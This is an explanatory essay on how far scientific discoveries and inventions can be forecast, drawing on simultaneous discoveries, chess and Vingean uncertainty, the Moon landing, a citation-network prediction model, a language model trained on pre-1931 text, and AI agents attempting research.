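It is often easiest to forecast who will work on what, and the intentional stance is well suited to this. When Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus in January 2020, anyone who knew what vaccine companies do and want could predict that many would start working on a vaccine. Predicting when they would finish was harder. Many experts expected a vaccine to take at least a year to eighteen months, but Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested one less than eleven months after the genome appeared.

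Scientists make forecasts like these whenever they apply for funding. According to Sturm's *Scientific innovation* (2019), the European Research Council asks for "high-risk" and "high-gain" ideas, but also expects applicants to show that their projects are important and feasible. Applicants have to argue that a question is worth answering and that their methods are likely to work before they know the answer.

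Sturm also argues that no existing theory of rationality satisfactorily explains scientific innovation, whether it describes ideal reasoners or people with limited time and knowledge. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict a new idea by asking what a rational scientist would think of next. It matters less for predicting what a scientist will work on, because scientists usually choose problems that people in their field can already describe.

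Experts can still be badly wrong about which problems will be solved first. The mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which David Hilbert compared three problems. Hilbert hoped to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in his own lifetime, and thought the youngest people in the room might live to see one of Fermat's last theorem. But he said nobody there would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians proved this about ten years later. Fermat's last theorem wasn't proved until the 1990s, and Hilbert died in 1943 without seeing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He was wrong because he had no way to tell how long each proof would take to find, not because he lacked a concept needed to understand the problems.

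### Discoveries made more than once

Different people have independently made many of the same inventions at about the same time, which would be unlikely if inventions depended mainly on one person's unpredictable inspiration. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought their clients' telephone designs to the US Patent Office on the same day.

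Ogburn and Thomas explained this by the state of the culture. An invention combines things people already have, so once the parts are available and enough able people are interested, somebody is likely to put them together. Darwin and Wallace had both seen how species vary from place to place, and both said that reading Malthus had helped them. Although his essay forecast poorly, it gave them both the same idea they had been missing.

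The list doesn't show how common such coincidences are, because Ogburn and Thomas left out inventions that only one person made. The list also depends on what counts as the same invention. Newton and Leibniz used different notation for calculus and thought about it differently, and Gray's telephone had a different transmitter from the one in most of Bell's early drawings.

Even a high rate of coincidence wouldn't prove that a particular discovery was bound to happen. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree. Suppose a thousand people in blindfolds each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average:

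- 368 apples will have nobody reaching for them
- 368 will have one person reaching for them
- 264 will have two or more

More than 40 per cent of the apples that anyone reaches for will be "simultaneous discoveries", yet each apple has a 37 per cent chance of being missed. If another thousand people try each year and the missed apples stay on the tree, a given apple has only about a 5 per cent chance of still being there after three years. A forecaster using this model can be fairly confident that someone will pick a particular apple within a few years, but not about who will pick it or whether it will happen this year.

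Real discoveries are harder to forecast because nobody can see all the possibilities in advance. A forecaster in 1870 could have listed the telephone, since people had already tried to send speech along a wire, but a forecaster in 1830 would have had to think of natural selection before listing it. Simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that timing depends on shared conditions, which somebody might measure, but a forecaster can't use them to work out what a new idea will be.

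### Knowing the result without the moves

Dennett noted that a chess player may be better than the predictor at finding the best move. Yudkowsky draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines the world champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either of them. But he still expects Kasparov to win, because believing that Kasparov is better lets him predict the final position without predicting the moves that lead to it.

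Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. Someone who could always predict Kasparov's next move could play as well as Kasparov by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore can't always predict Kasparov's moves, but can still know a great deal about the result of the game.

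An observer can be far more confident about who will win a chess game than about which moves the winner will play. If an observer gives each of Kasparov's moves a 30 per cent chance, the probability of predicting all 40 moves of a game is 0.3⁴⁰, or about one in a billion trillion. The same observer may be 99 per cent sure that Kasparov will beat an amateur. This uncertainty about his moves differs from uncertainty about dice, because a machine that replaced Kasparov and chose moves at random, using the observer's probabilities, would soon blunder and probably lose. The observer expects Kasparov to win because he aims his moves at winning, in ways the observer can't see.

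The Moon landing is an example from engineering. In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA hadn't yet decided how. It could send one huge rocket all the way, assemble a spacecraft in orbit around the Earth, or leave the main ship in orbit around the Moon and send down a small lander. It chose the lander in July 1962, and two astronauts used one to reach the surface in July 1969.

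In 1961, someone who knew only the goal, the budget and the skill of the engineers could have predicted the Moon landing with some confidence, without knowing which plan would be chosen. They could also have worked out part of the design by asking what any successful plan must do. The Moon has almost no air, so parachutes wouldn't work there, and the craft would need a rocket to slow down. The astronauts would need to bring oxygen, and a shield to protect them from the heat of returning to Earth.

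But a goal and a large budget aren't always enough. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. The researchers were as able as the rocket engineers and at least as motivated. But engineers in 1961 already understood the physics of getting to the Moon, whereas nobody in 1971 understood most of what makes a cell cancerous. An observer can judge Kasparov's strength from his record in thousands of chess games, but a new scientific problem has no such record, and estimating its difficulty may require some of the knowledge that would solve it.

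A follower of Deutsch could say that chess is a poor model for this reason, since its rules never change and a player only searches among moves that anyone can list. This is a good objection to assuming that skill automatically carries over to any problem. It is weaker against the example of the Moon landing, which required much new engineering knowledge and still happened on schedule.

### Predicting discoveries from who knows what

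Some discoveries link things that scientists can already name, such as a drug and a disease it turns out to treat. In 2023 Jamshid Sourati and James Evans tested whether a program could predict these links better if it also had information about the scientists. They studied treatments for diseases and materials with useful properties, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity.

Earlier programs relied on the content of published papers, and might predict that a material had a certain property if papers used similar words about both. Sourati and Evans built a network that also includes the scientists who wrote the papers. Their program takes random walks through it, for example from a material to a chemist who has written about it, then to another paper by the same chemist, and on to a property mentioned there. If many walks connect a material to a property, at least one scientist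 is probably in a position to notice the link.

Including information about the scientists improved predictions of later discoveries by up to 400 per cent compared with using research content alone. A gain of that size would raise correct predictions from five in a hundred to twenty-five. The improvement was greatest where there was little relevant literature, which makes sense because a program that reads only the content has little data to use there. The method could also predict which scientists would make a discovery.

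The program uses scientists' expertise and how closely they are connected to a topic, but doesn't represent what any of them wants or believes. This is like predicting Maria's route from the routes she has walked before. Past papers reflect past goals, but the program can't detect that those goals have changed until new papers appear. In January 2020, anyone who read the news and knew what researchers cared about could have predicted at once that thousands of them would move to the coronavirus, while new papers would have taken time to show it. Adding goals to a model like this would be a useful test of the intentional stance, since it would show how much they improve predictions made from expertise alone.

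The results also depend on what counts as success. If a material has a useful property but nobody checks, a prediction that it does will count as a mistake. So the program is partly predicting where scientists will look. Sourati and Evans took advantage of this by reversing the method to search for promising links that no scientist was well placed to notice. They call these "alien" hypotheses, and expect that people might otherwise not consider them until the distant future.

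MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to any of this, because the program chooses from a list of materials, drugs and properties that already have names. It couldn't have predicted the first antibiotic before anyone had the concept of one.

### A language model from 1930

People who know that a discovery happened have trouble judging whether people in the past could have foreseen it. A language model trained only on text from before the discovery mostly avoids this problem. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on books, newspapers, patents and other English text from before 1931.

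They measured how surprised it was by almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature called "On This Day". Surprise here means how improbable the model considers the text:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

A byte is about one letter. The logarithm is the same one used to count the walker's moves in bits. Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. For a 100-letter description, an extra 0.1 bits per byte means the model assigns the text a probability about a thousand times lower.

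Descriptions of events after 1930 were harder for the model to predict than descriptions of earlier events. The difficulty increased most for events of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. This would happen if the world gradually became harder to foresee, but there are other explanations. The descriptions contain words and names that were new after 1930, which could make a sentence hard to predict even if the event itself was foreseeable. The training data also included some later text by mistake, from which the model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. That may have made the 1930s and 1940s look more predictable than they were.

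Levine and colleagues also propose testing whether such models can arrive at inventions and ideas that came after their training data. Their examples include Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers. They mention Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They had no results from such tests when they introduced the model in April 2026.

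These examples would test different abilities. People had been trying to build helicopters for decades before 1931, so a model would already have the concept and would need to solve an engineering problem. Turing's imaginary computing machine is much closer to what MacIntyre meant by a radically new concept. To test whether a model could invent it, researchers would have to give the model only the mathematical problem Turing was working on. If they instead showed it a description of the machine and measured its surprise, they would be supplying the concept themselves.

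The result closest to an invention that Levine and colleagues report is in computer programming. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, the model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size, but all the models did far worse than models trained on the web.

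### When the answer is a number

A forecaster can state every possible answer in advance and still choose the wrong one. In 2000, geneticists at a conference began betting on how many genes in the human genome carry instructions for making proteins. Many of the bets were above 50,000.

The lowest bet, 25,947, came closest, but even that was too high. Geneticists now put the number at about 20,000.

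A better forecast of the number of human genes required no new concept. Anyone could have written down 20,000, and a careful forecaster could have given some probability to every range of numbers. That counts against Deutsch's claim that we can't assign probabilities where new knowledge is involved, at least when the possible answers are known. The geneticists were still wrong. Many of them assumed that humans must need far more genes than a simple worm, which in fact has about as many.

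### A forecaster that can invent

In MacIntyre's story, the forecaster describes an invention and so becomes its inventor. Researchers can use this idea to test AI systems by asking a model for a method that people have found but that the model has never seen. The model can succeed only by inventing that method or one as good.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies from 2026 that come close to this. Researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper, up to six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the paper's authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

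These failures are about particular questions in AI research. AI systems can find things that human experts have missed, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check each step. In 2022, DeepMind's program AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) using 47 multiplications. The previous best method, which had stood for more than fifty years, needed 49. The new method works only in a kind of arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1. Two case studies don't show that an AI could never predict the content of a human invention by working it out first.

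Such an AI would still need to know people well to predict when they would arrive at an invention. Stockfish plays chess far better than any human but predicts human moves worse than Maia, which learned from human mistakes. Similarly, an AI that saw the best battery design might wrongly expect engineers to find it next year, when they would actually spend ten years improving a worse one. It would have to know what they understood, what they were trying to build and which ideas they tended to overlook. Sourati and Evans's program uses a little of this knowledge, since it accounts for what each scientist is in a position to notice.

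Popper's limit would also apply to the AI's forecasts of its own discoveries. It might predict from its record on similar problems that it would solve a new one by Friday, but it couldn't know the solution sooner without having already solved the problem. People predicting the AI would be in Yudkowsky's position with Kasparov. They might know which problem it was working on and be confident that it would succeed, without knowing its method until they read it.

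Telling people about an invention would also make the forecast impossible to test. If the AI sealed a battery design in an envelope and predicted that engineers would reach the same design in 2035, anyone could check the prediction that year. If it published the design instead, engineers would start building the battery, and nobody could find out when they would have invented it themselves.
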